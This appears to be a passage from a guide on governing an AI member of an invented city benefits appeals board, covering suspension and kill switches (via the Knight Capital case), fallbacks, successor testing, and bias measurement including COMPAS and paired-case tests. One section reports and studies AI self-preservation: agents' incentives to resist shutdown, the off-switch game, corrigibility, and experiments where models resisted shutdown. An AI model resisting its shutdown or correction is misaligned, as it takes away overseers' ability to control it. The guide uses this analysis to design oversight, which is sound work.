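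The total can also hide a weakness at catching one kind of error. Suppose ten of the 50 seeded errors were refusals over missing payslips, and she caught two of those ten and 28 of the other 40. If she were equally good at catching both kinds, she would catch so few of the payslip errors less than 1% of the time. The board could fairly conclude that she is worse at catching payslip errors, but ten cases are too few to measure her catch rate for them precisely (the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%).

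The test measured the overseer, so its result isn't a reason to remove the AI. But the board should stop treating her approval as evidence that the AI handles self-employed tenants correctly. The department could explain the payslip problem to her, cut her caseload and ask for another test. Until she passes, staff should decide those tenants' claims without seeing the AI's answer first.

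## How is an AI member switched off and replaced while the institution keeps working?

Suppose four members of the invented appeals board have voted to suspend the AI. Somebody now has to stop it, and somebody has to take over its work. It receives about 50 routine claims every working day, and some of the tenants waiting on these claims are already late with the rent. Stockbrokers have had to solve the same problem more quickly, and one of them took the steps in the wrong order.

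### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, sent customers' share orders to the exchanges through an automated router, which split them into smaller orders where necessary. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the function was in use, a counter stopped it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether the old function still worked. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order settling its case against the firm.

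In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that used to switch on the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started the old function, which had no counter and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost over $460 million on these accidental positions. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

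Knight could have stopped much sooner. From about 8 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't display that limit, and Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders.

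Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they spread the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function there too. They should have disconnected the router first and looked for the cause afterwards. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, a technician who took the firm out of the market would have risked her job if she was wrong.

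### Kill switches in trading rules

The EU requires trading firms to have a kill switch. Under Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains that a firm with several trading systems doesn't need one button for all of them, but a single decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw every order, or any subset, at once.

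The American rule that Knight broke relies more on automatic limits. Brokers must have controls that block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control over these limits, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the views of the regulator's staff. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015), guidance from the body that supervises American brokers, suggests that firms should also be able to disable an algorithm quickly, in as few steps as possible.

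An institution would do well to have both a limit and an off switch, because a limit works when nobody is watching, and a switch can be used for faults that nobody thought to set a limit for.

Parts of the trading model don't suit public decisions. A customer whose broker has stopped trading can usually go to another one, but a tenant has only one housing department. Cancelling a pending order may lose somebody a good price, but somebody still has to decide a pending claim, because cancelling it would leave a tenant without money she may be entitled to.

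Knight also had a strong reason to stop, because it was losing its own money and could see its position growing. The housing department, by contrast, saves money when the AI wrongly refuses a claim. A limit on volume would not detect these errors, because an AI that wrongly refuses 30 self-employed tenants still decides 1,000 claims a month. The city therefore needs the error-rate triggers in its charter as well as a switch. Unlike a broker cancelling its own orders, it also owes tenants an explanation.

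### Stopping the AI and its vote

The department first has to stop the AI from deciding routine claims and voting on appeals, even if nobody knows the cause of the fault yet. It also has to deal with decisions the AI has made but the office hasn't sent out, which are the closest equivalent to Knight's unexecuted orders. If the suspected fault is wrongful refusal, staff can send out the grants and hold the refusals until a person has read them. Holding everything would be simpler, but it would delay money for tenants whom even an overly strict system found eligible.

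The department could also stop the AI from handling only the claims from self-employed tenants and let it continue with the other 900. In the first few days, though, the department may be doing little more than guessing which tenants are affected, so stopping the AI completely is safer if staff can handle the extra work.

The next step is to revoke the AI's access, because an instruction to stop may not reach every part of the system. Reid and colleagues describe an AI agent as a language model surrounded by software that turns the model's output into actions and gives it access to tools. The department may not control the model, but it can cancel the AI's logins to the payment system, the case files and the account that sends letters. It should also look for scheduled jobs, backup copies and other programs that act on the AI's output.

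Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can do this alone only if it governs every agent involved. If the city's AI has been exchanging messages with a bank's agent, the city can close its own end of the connection, but it has to ask the bank to close the other.

At least two people in the department should be able to revoke the AI's access at any hour, without asking the software company. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) recommends that trading firms have outsourcing contracts that let them suspend or end algorithmic trading without needing the supplier's consent or intervention.

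The chair then takes the AI off the list of voters, which can affect the quorum. Suppose the charter requires more than half of the members to attend, which means six of ten with the AI or five of nine without it. If the suspended AI still counts as a member, five people can't hold a hearing, and tenants have to wait. The charter can avoid this by setting the quorum at five human members, whether or not the AI is sitting.

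While the AI is suspended, the board can't tie if all nine people attend, but if one is ill, it can split four to four on an appeal. Under a rule that a tied appeal fails, the original refusal stands even if the suspended AI made it. During a suspension, the board should instead rehear a tied appeal with a substitute member. If the tenant can't wait for a rehearing, the chair could have a casting vote, which is easier to accept for one appeal than for removing the AI.

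### Preserving the evidence and telling people

Staff should stop the AI first, because copying takes time, and then copy its exact version, instructions and logs for the review board before anyone attempts a repair. FINRA suggests that firms archive old versions of their code so they can retrieve them. If the software company hosts the model, the city may be unable to copy it, so the contract should require the company to keep that version available to investigators for, say, a year.

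The log should record which version and which instructions produced each decision, much as a European trading firm must be able to trace each order to an algorithm. It should also record small changes. ESMA warns that a series of minor recalibrations can add up to a material change in a model's output that no one has tested.

The department then has to tell the people affected. Tenants with pending claims need to know that a person will decide those claims, how long it may take and where to get emergency help. The department should also notify tenants whom the AI recently refused, because their time to appeal may run out while the city investigates. The city can pause that deadline before deciding whether to reopen past cases. If it writes to tenants before anyone has confirmed the fault, it should tell them that the investigation is still going on.

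The software company, the review board and other public bodies that use the same model also need to know. Within the department, notices should go to named people who must reply. Knight's 97 emails went to a group, and nobody acted on them before the market opened.

### Who decides the claims now?

Pending claims move to a fallback, which the department should have prepared before anything went wrong. It has four main choices.

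| Fallback | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | They can notice facts that the AI ignored | Slow, expensive and dependent on practice | Possible refusals and unclear claims |
| An earlier version of the AI | Available within hours if somebody has kept it | It may have the same fault, or apply an old law | A fault that began with a known update |
| A simpler rule | Easy to check by hand | It settles only the clearest claims | Tenants who plainly qualify |
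| A second system, already running in parallel | It has a record on the same claims | The city pays for it every month, and it may make the same mistakes | Work that staff could not cover |

Staff are the obvious choice, but the department may not have enough of them. Suppose it receives 1,000 routine claims a month, and each takes 40 minutes to decide from scratch. The claims then take about 667 hours, so the department needs five people working 150 hours a month each. If it can spare only two, they will decide 450 claims in the first month and leave 550 waiting. If the board renews the suspension for a second month, 1,100 tenants will be waiting by the end of it.

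A simpler rule could close much of that gap. It might grant every claim where the papers are complete and the income is well below the limit, and pass the rest to staff. If it settles 400 of the 1,000 claims, the remaining 600 take 400 hours, which three people can manage. The rule should never refuse a claim, so that its mistakes cost the city some money but leave no eligible tenant without benefit. The city could also make provisional payments to tenants who have waited more than two weeks, but it should be slow to demand the money back, because people will have spent it on rent.

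Even if the fault clearly began with an update, staff should test the earlier version on old claims before letting it decide live ones. The Knight technicians had no time to do this because they had left the router connected.

A second system can run in parallel, deciding the same claims as the AI each month, with its decisions used only if the AI is suspended. By then the department knows how the two systems differ, and their disagreements may have revealed the fault that led to the suspension. The second system is less useful if it is another language model, because such models often make the same mistakes. For the appeals board, the simpler rule combined with staff is probably the best fallback. A city with 20,000 claims a month might have to pay for the parallel system.

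The department should rehearse its fallback, whatever form it takes. ESMA explains that European trading firms have to test whether their systems can process twice the highest volume of the previous six months. The department could give all routine claims to the fallback for one week a year and see how many pile up.

### Lost skills and a single supplier

A fallback that depends on staff gets weaker the longer the AI works well. After a few years, the people who used to decide routine claims may have left, and their successors may have seen only complicated ones. The monthly sample of 200 claims, which the charter already requires staff to decide again, can help prevent this. At 40 minutes per claim, the sample takes about 133 hours a month, or nearly one full-time post. Sharing the work across the whole team keeps everyone in practice, and the results also measure the AI's accuracy. The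 city will be tempted to cut the sample because it looks like paying people to redo finished work.

A city can also easily overlook its dependence on a single supplier until it wants to leave. The supplier may hold the model, the logs and the test results, and employ the only people who understand the setup. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes brokers that relied on vendors' controls without understanding them, or allowed a trading venue to set their financial limits.

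To reduce this dependence, the contract should give the city ownership of its instructions and test claims, logs in a format that other software can read, and the right to extend the service for a few months while it moves to another supplier. Buying the second system from a different company may not help much if both companies resell the same model, so the city should ask each company which model it uses.

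### Investigating, then restoring or replacing

The review board can now investigate without affecting any tenant. Investigators run the preserved copy on the disputed claims and change one thing at a time. For example, they might give the current model the old instructions, then give the previous model the current ones. If the refusals disappear only when they delete the line about payslips, the fault is in the instructions. A language model may give different answers to the same claim, so they should run each claim several times.

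The board can restore the AI if investigators find the cause and the repair works on the copy. Replacing the AI makes more sense if the cause is still unknown when the suspension ends, or if the supplier can't or won't fix the fault. Permanent removal from the seat still takes six votes.

A repaired system also needs new tests. ESMA lists changed decision rules, retraining and a new supplier among the reasons to consider retesting a trading algorithm. The city could use the same list for its AI.

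### Testing a successor and giving it powers in stages

The department should decide how to test the candidates before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could choose a test that its preferred candidate passes. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the British version of the EU trading regulation, similarly requires firms to establish clear methods for developing and testing an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it.

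Past claims are good for testing a replacement AI if staff have decided them again under the current law. Comparing the replacement's decisions with the old AI's would miss any fault the two share. Suppliers shouldn't see the test claims beforehand, because they could adjust their systems to pass.

The test also has to include enough claims from the groups that matter. If a successor makes no mistakes on n claims, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for its true error rate is about 3/n. For self-employed tenants, that is about 10% after 30 claims without a mistake and about 1% after 300. With 100 such claims a month, the department can collect 300 from one quarter's records.

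A system that passes can take over gradually. For two months, it could decide every routine claim without its decisions taking effect, while staff check a sample. It could then decide 100 claims a month, with a person reading each decision before the letter goes out. Next, it could grant claims on its own while staff handle the ones it would refuse, and finally it could decide all 1,000. FINRA similarly recommends testing trading algorithms in a limited pilot and expanding it only as results are confirmed.

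Introducing a replacement in stages doesn't reveal every fault. Knight also installed its new code in stages, but the eighth server caused no losses until the kind of order that triggered its fault arrived on 1 August. A pilot therefore has to include the cases most likely to cause trouble. Here, at least half of the 100 claims should come from self-employed tenants.

The successor also needs limits that staff can't casually override. ESMA calls these "hard blocks" and expects firms to apply them both to an original order and to the smaller orders that software splits it into, because many small orders can add up to a large mistake. The department could limit the number of refusals a day as well as the size of each payment. If the AI normally refuses ten claims a day, it might stop automatically at 25.

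None of this qualifies the successor for a seat on the appeals board, which involves different work. The board can hear appeals with nine members until somebody fills the seat. A new AI could start as an adviser, giving written opinions that members open only after noting their own provisional views. The body that appoints AI members could consider giving it a vote after six months.

### Why a system might have reason to oppose removal

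So far the procedure has assumed that the AI won't interfere with its own removal. A simple benefits program won't, because it can't take its removal into account. But an AI agent that plans ahead to reach a goal generally can't reach it after being switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death. For example, an agent whose goal is to reduce the backlog of claims might work out that the backlog will grow while it is suspended.

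Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this problem in 2016 with a model called the off-switch game. In the game, a system can act at once, switch itself off, or let a person decide whether it may act. It is trying to benefit her but isn't sure whether the action will. Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being worth +40 to her and a 10% chance of being worth −60. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 30 on average, and switching off is worth 0.

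If the person always judged correctly, she would allow the good action and block the bad one, so deferring to her would be worth 36. Now suppose that she errs at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. She blocks a share e of the good actions and allows a share e of the bad ones, so deferring is worth

36(1−e) − 6e = 36 − 42e.

This is more than 30 only if e is below one seventh, or about 14%. A system in this position has a reason to accept the off switch as long as the person holding it is fairly reliable.

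Real overseers may make one kind of error more often than the other. If an overseer catches 60% of errors and overturns 5% of correct decisions, deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 40 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 60 = 31.8. This is still slightly better than acting at once, even though she misses 40% of errors.

The result also depends on how confident the system is in its own judgement. If it puts the chance that the action is good at 99%, deferring looks better only if the person errs less than about 1.5% of the time. Suppose the true chance is 90% and the person errs 5% of the time. The overconfident system calculates that acting is worth 39 and deferring 37.6, so it acts, even though acting is really worth 30 and deferring 33.9. An AI could make this kind of mistake by wrongly refusing self-employed tenants because it is sure that a missing payslip means missing income.

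The game also assumes that the system shares the person's aims. If the system's goal is to close as many claims as possible, uncertainty about what is good for tenants gives it no reason to defer.

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown even when these conflict with its current goals. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues examined the idea of rewarding a system for shutting down. If the reward is too small, the system does better by preventing people from shutting it down. If the reward is too large, the system does better by getting itself shut down, perhaps by misbehaving. A reward that makes shutting down and continuing equally good for the system removes both incentives, but gives it no reason to keep the shutdown switch working.

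The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even if they have to give up something they value. The more an agent values the distant future, the more it will give up. He has proposed training agents to have no preference between outcomes in which shutdown comes at different times. These results concern idealised agents, and it isn't clear how closely today's language models resemble them, but some experiments have found AI models resisting shutdown.

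The city can take precautions without settling this debate. The department should keep the AI's credentials, the backup copies and any draft suspension order where the AI can't read or change them. If the review board has questions for the AI, it can ask the preserved copy, which has no access to the payment system or the staff's email.

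## What counts as systematic bias in an automated official?

The invented city's AI wrongly refuses 30 self-employed tenants a month, and almost everyone would call that bias. Bias is harder to judge when an automated official refuses one group more often because fewer of its members qualify, or when it looks fair on one measure and unfair on another. In the best-known dispute, over a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, each side could support its position with a reasonable measure of fairness.

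### Error, disparity and discrimination

Suppose that 100 self-employed tenants and 900 others claim each month, and that 80 of the self-employed and 750 of the others are eligible. If the AI made its 40 monthly errors at random, about four would affect self-employed tenants. Chance could explain seven in one month, but not 30 every month. A tenant can still lose her home because of a random error, but she is no more likely than anyone else to be affected by another one when she next claims.

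A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, and it can arise without any errors. If the law bars most full-time students from housing benefit, an AI that applies the law perfectly will refuse most who apply. Those students may have good reason to object to the law, but not to how the AI applied it.

Whether a disparity is unlawful depends on the statute. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers only employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court read it as prohibiting some practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group more than others. The employer had required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both disproportionately excluded black applicants. The employer lost even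 though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the current three steps of a disparate-impact claim. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that would reduce the disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

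Title VII would not help the self-employed tenants, because it covers neither housing benefit nor a person's type of work. The three steps are still a good way to think about their case. The line about payslips causes the disparity, and a tax return would prove income about as well. A charter can treat the disparity as bias even if no court would.

### Leaning towards the city, a large firm or the supplier

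Bias can also favour an institution or a company. This kind of bias is hard to define, because an AI that is equally likely to get any claim wrong can still make most of its errors in the institution's favour. Suppose that 35 of the AI's 40 errors are wrongful refusals, which save the city money, and five are wrongful grants. Because 830 of the 1,000 tenants are eligible, an AI that got 4% of all claims wrong, whatever the right answer, would produce a similar split of about 33 wrongful refusals and seven wrongful grants.

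Error rates are a better guide to bias than error counts. The AI wrongly refuses 4.2% of eligible tenants and wrongly grants 2.9% of ineligible claims, which is a slight lean towards the city. That lean comes entirely from its decisions about self-employed tenants. Among the other 900 tenants, the AI wrongly refuses 0.7% of those who are eligible and wrongly grants 3.3% of ineligible claims, so it leans towards tenants.

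When an AI scores bids for city contracts, large firms may win more often because they submit better bids, so their higher win rate doesn't by itself show bias. The AI is biased towards large firms if it persistently scores their bids higher than independent reviewers do, without doing the same for small firms. To check whether the AI favours its own supplier, the city could compare tenders in which the supplier has a stake with similar tenders in which it has none. A more direct test would be to have the AI score the same bid twice, changing only the bidder's name.

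### The four-fifths rule

The simplest measure of disparity is the ratio of two approval rates:

approval ratio = (approval rate of one group) ÷ (approval rate of the group with the highest rate).

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other US agencies adopted guidelines that use this ratio for hiring and promotion. Agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The housing AI approves 50 of the 100 self-employed claims and 750 of the other 900, so the ratio is 50% ÷ 83.3%, or 0.6. If every decision were correct, the ratio would be 0.96.

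The rule allows exceptions. A gap smaller than its threshold may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not if it is based on small numbers. An employer can also defend a test that has adverse impact by showing that it is valid for the job.

The ratio of two groups' approval rates is easy to calculate because it doesn't require knowing who was eligible. This is also its main weakness, because it would make an AI that correctly refuses ineligible students look biased. The ratio can also hide a serious disparity when approvals are common. If an AI approves 99% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio is 0.96, which is close to 1, but the AI refuses the second group five times as often.

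The US government now rejects the reasoning behind the guidelines. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the executive branch, concluded that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. It argues that such liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that discarding the results was unlawful because the department lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for using them.

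In 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close most pending investigations of disparate impact, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. On 16 October 2026 it submitted for review a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, planned to take effect in January 2027. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) explains that people could still sue because liability comes from Title VII itself.

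The New Haven example is a warning for cities too. A department that adjusts its AI until approval rates match across groups may end up deciding claims by group membership. The risk is smaller if the department responds to a low ratio between those rates only by investigating the cause.

### Error rates, predictive value and calibration

The other common measures require someone to establish the right answers. Suppose the housing department buys a second tool, which flags claims that probably misstate the tenant's income. A flagged tenant waits three more weeks while staff check the claim. The table shows invented results for 600 claims.

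| | Self-employed | Other tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated income, flagged | 105 | 63 |
| Misstated income, not flagged | 45 | 27 |
| Correct income, flagged | 70 | 42 |
| Correct income, not flagged | 80 | 168 |
| Total | 300 | 300 |

Statisticians call a flag a positive, so a false positive here is a correct claim that the tool flags.

| Measure | Formula | Self-employed | Other tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
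| Approval rate, here payment without delay | Claims not flagged ÷ all claims | 41.7% | 65% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Correct claims flagged ÷ all correct claims | 46.7% | 20% |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | Misstated claims not flagged ÷ all misstated claims | 30% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Misstated claims flagged ÷ all flagged claims | 60% | 60% |

A supplier could truthfully say that a flag is equally reliable for both groups, even though the tool is more than twice as likely to delay a correct claim if the tenant is self-employed.

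Calibration applies to tools that give a score. In Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a score is well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the predicted outcome, whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = b) for every score s,

where Y = 1 means that the outcome occurs, S is the score, and R is the group. If 70% of self-employed claims with a score of 8 misstate income, so should 70% of other claims with that score.

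Equal predictive value doesn't guarantee calibration. The flag isn't calibrated when treated as a score with two values, because 36% of unflagged self-employed claims misstate income, compared with 14% of other unflagged claims. A calibrated score can also have unequal predictive value above a cut-off if one group's scores tend to be further above it.

### Why the measures conflict

The tool in the table has unequal false-positive rates because the groups have different base rates. The base rate, p, is the share of a group's claims that misstate income. It is 0.5 for the self-employed and 0.3 for the others.

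In a group of N claims, pN misstate income, and the tool flags pN(1−FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of correct claims that the tool flags, and dividing by all (1−p)N correct claims gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

With a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false-negative rate of 0.3 in both groups, the false-positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 46.7%, for the self-employed and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 20%, for the others. This gap can arise even if nobody designed the tool to be harsher on the self-employed.

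The department could equalise the error rates by giving up equal predictive value. For example, it could flag correct claims from other tenants more often, until their false-positive rate was also 46.7%. That would delay another 56 correct claims without helping any self-employed tenants, and only 39% of flags on other tenants would be right. A more accurate tool would be better, but even a perfect one would leave 50% of self-employed claims and 70% of other claims unflagged, a ratio of 0.71, which is below four-fifths.

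*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Its first condition is calibration within each group, in the stricter sense that 70% of the people who score 0.7 must have the predicted outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome must get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same must hold for people who don't. A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close to meeting them only if one of these exceptions nearly holds.

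Another exception to the identity is a tool that never flags a correct claim. Its predictive value is 100% and its false-positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates, and it can miss the same share of misstated claims in each. Never flagging a correct claim is easier than predicting perfectly, and it is one attraction of tools that act only on the clearest cases.

### The COMPAS dispute

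COMPAS scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 and checked whether they reoffended within two years.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of higher risk. Among people who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had such a score. Among people who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

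Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, "unequivocally" rejected ProPublica's conclusion that the tool was biased against black defendants in its *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on predictive value, which was similar for the two groups. By ProPublica's own figures, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended. Other researchers found that the scores were well calibrated.

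In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova showed that, given this difference, a tool with equal predictive value for both groups could not also have equal error rates. By the same formula, if COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false-negative rate for white defendants as for black defendants, the difference in reoffending rates alone would still have produced a false-positive rate of only about 27% for white defendants, compared with 45% for black defendants.

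The theorems therefore showed that both sides' figures could be right, and that Northpointe could not have equalised the error rates without giving up equal predictive value, but not which of the two matters more. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, but that does not help a person who stays in jail because of a high score and would not have reoffended. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* took the new results to show that the bias comes from the test's design. More accurately, it comes from using a test with that design on groups with different recorded rates of reoffending.

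Those recorded rates may be wrong. ProPublica counted new criminal charges, not crimes, so if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, 51% is too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that a data-processing error had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected the predictive values but hardly changed the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

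COMPAS looked worse by the preferred measure of its developer, Northpointe, when ProPublica divided defendants by sex. Of the women it rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### What the charter has to choose

Before the AI decides its first claim, the charter should specify the measure of bias, the groups, the standard of comparison and the tolerated gap, because after a dispute begins, each side can pick the measure that suits it.

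The measure of bias should reflect the harm. In housing benefit, wrongful refusals do the most damage, so the charter could track the share of eligible tenants whom the AI refuses. Dividing by all claims would understate the harm to a group with few eligible members. If only 20% of a group's claimants qualify, the AI could refuse all of them and its wrongful refusals would still be only 20% of the group's claims. For the tool that flags misstated incomes, the harm is the delay to correct claims, which averages about ten days for the self-employed and four for other tenants. If a flag instead led to a phone call offering help with the form, the city should worry more about the people the tool misses. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", so a city can't leave the choice of measure to its statisticians.

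The charter should list the groups to compare, including those the law protects and any others the AI's design might disadvantage, such as people without payslips. A tool can pass a bias test when people are grouped one way and fail when they are grouped another way, as COMPAS did. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used ProPublica's data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else. Listing every possible group would produce false alarms by chance and include groups too small to judge, so the charter should also let the review board add a group when complaints point to one.

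The city can then compare the AI's decisions with a standard of equal approval rates across groups, with the law, or with the decisions of human colleagues. Comparing approval rates is quick, but any difference in eligibility between groups will look suspicious. Comparing each decision with the law is better for benefits, because the tenant has a right to what the law gives her, but it depends on staff applying the law correctly. If the staff who recheck the sample also treat a missing payslip as missing income, they will count the 30 wrongful refusals as correct, and the figures won't show the bias.

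The tolerated gap can be a ratio or a difference in percentage points, and the choice can reverse the result. The appeals board's charter limits a group's wrongful refusal rate to twice the rate for other tenants. Suppose that staff wrongly refused 10% of eligible self-employed tenants and 4% of the others before the AI was introduced, and that a repaired AI wrongly refuses 5% and 0.5%. The AI is better for both groups and narrows the gap from 6 points to 4.5, but the ratio rises from 2.5 to 10. Under the charter, self-employed tenants' claims would go back to staff, who wrongly refuse eligible tenants in that group twice as often as the AI does.

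### Comparing the AI with the people it replaced

This example is the best argument for comparing the AI with its predecessors. If the city removes the AI, people will probably do the work, so their record shows what tenants would get instead. It would also be odd to remove an AI for failing a standard that no person has met. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that human decision-makers face the same conflict between measures, and the European experiment with hiring and lending showed that they have biases of their own.

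But the old decisions may themselves have been unfair. If staff were unfair to self-employed tenants for years, an AI that is equally unfair would pass a comparison with those decisions, and the tenants would have no remedy because they had always been treated badly. An AI can also do more harm than staff with the same average bias, because a tenant who claims again may get a more careful official but would get the same AI.

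The comparison is also easy to get wrong. The AI decides only routine claims with complete papers, while staff used to decide complicated ones too, so the staff's higher error rate may reflect harder cases. The law and the mix of tenants may also have changed. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* studies the effect of COMPAS on judges' sentences in Broward County, using more than ten thousand court records from before and after the county introduced it. A city could make a similar comparison with benefit claims, but it would be safer to have staff and the AI decide the same current claims independently.

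The city should use the law to decide whether the AI is biased, and the human officials' record to decide who should handle the claims while the AI is being fixed. The charter could also require both a ratio above two and a gap of more than five percentage points between the groups' wrongful refusal rates before the city takes claims away from the AI. Under that rule, the repaired AI would keep its work, but the original would lose it because it wrongly refused 37.5% of eligible self-employed tenants and 0.7% of other eligible tenants.

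## How can test cases reveal bias?

Once the charter defines bias, people can look for it with a paired-case test. They give the AI two versions of a case that differ in only one attribute, such as the tenant's name, and compare its decisions. If the law requires the same decision in both versions and the AI decides them differently, at least one of its decisions is wrong. The test can therefore expose bias before anyone has worked out which tenants were eligible.

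### From job applications to software

The method comes from experiments on employers. Researchers answered job advertisements with invented applications, using names that suggested the applicant's race or sex, and counted the replies. In a well-known 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that employers called back applicants with white-sounding names, such as Emily and Greg, more often than applicants with Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha and Jamal.

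Experiments that send employers similar CVs under different names are better at exposing discrimination in a labour market than in one firm. An employer who received the same CV from both Emily and Lakisha would probably become suspicious, so researchers have to vary the applications and average the replies of many employers. If an AI system keeps no memory between cases, a review board can give it the same CV a thousand times under each name and measure whether that particular system treats the names differently.

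### Running the test

Suppose the review board in the invented city wants to know whether the housing AI treats two ethnic groups, A and B, alike. It starts with 200 closed claims. Claims that plainly qualify will probably succeed under any name, so the sample should include many borderline ones. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test for anti-Muslim bias, uses borderline cases. In one, a loan applicant has a credit score of 688 when the minimum is 700, and debt payments of 39% of income when the limit is 36%. Borderline claims make bias easier to find, but the gap between the groups will be larger than in ordinary claims.

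The board then makes two copies of each claim and changes the name everywhere it appears, including on payslips and in email addresses. It should draw the names from a pool, in case the AI reacts to one in particular. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses five names for each combination of race and gender, and recalculates the results with each name left out in turn.

The AI decides each copy in a separate session, with the same version, instructions and file format as for live claims. Because a language model's answers can vary randomly, the board runs each copy five times and takes the majority decision. It also runs control pairs, in which both names come from the same group. If 200 control pairs produce 20 disagreements, ten in each direction, the AI is inconsistent but not biased.

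Suppose the 200 real pairs produce these results.

| | Granted as B | Refused as B |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as A | 130 | 24 |
| Refused as A | 8 | 38 |

The AI made the same decision on both copies of 168 claims, so those pairs are no help in telling which group it favours. If names made no difference, the other 32 pairs would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is:

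(24 − 8)² ÷ (24 + 8) = 256 ÷ 32 = 8.0.

The AI grants 77% of the claims under A names and 69% under B names, a gap of 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 13. If the names made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about five times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.005).

Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the board had used 200 claims for group A and a different 200 for group B, the same approval rates would have given a p-value of about 0.07, because the claims themselves might have differed. The test also needs enough pairs. With 50 pairs and a split of six to two, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

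Staff should then decide the 32 disputed claims without seeing the AI's answers. If the 24 tenants were eligible, the AI is wrongly refusing people in group B. If they weren't, it is wrongly granting claims to people in group A, which is still bias but needs a different fix.

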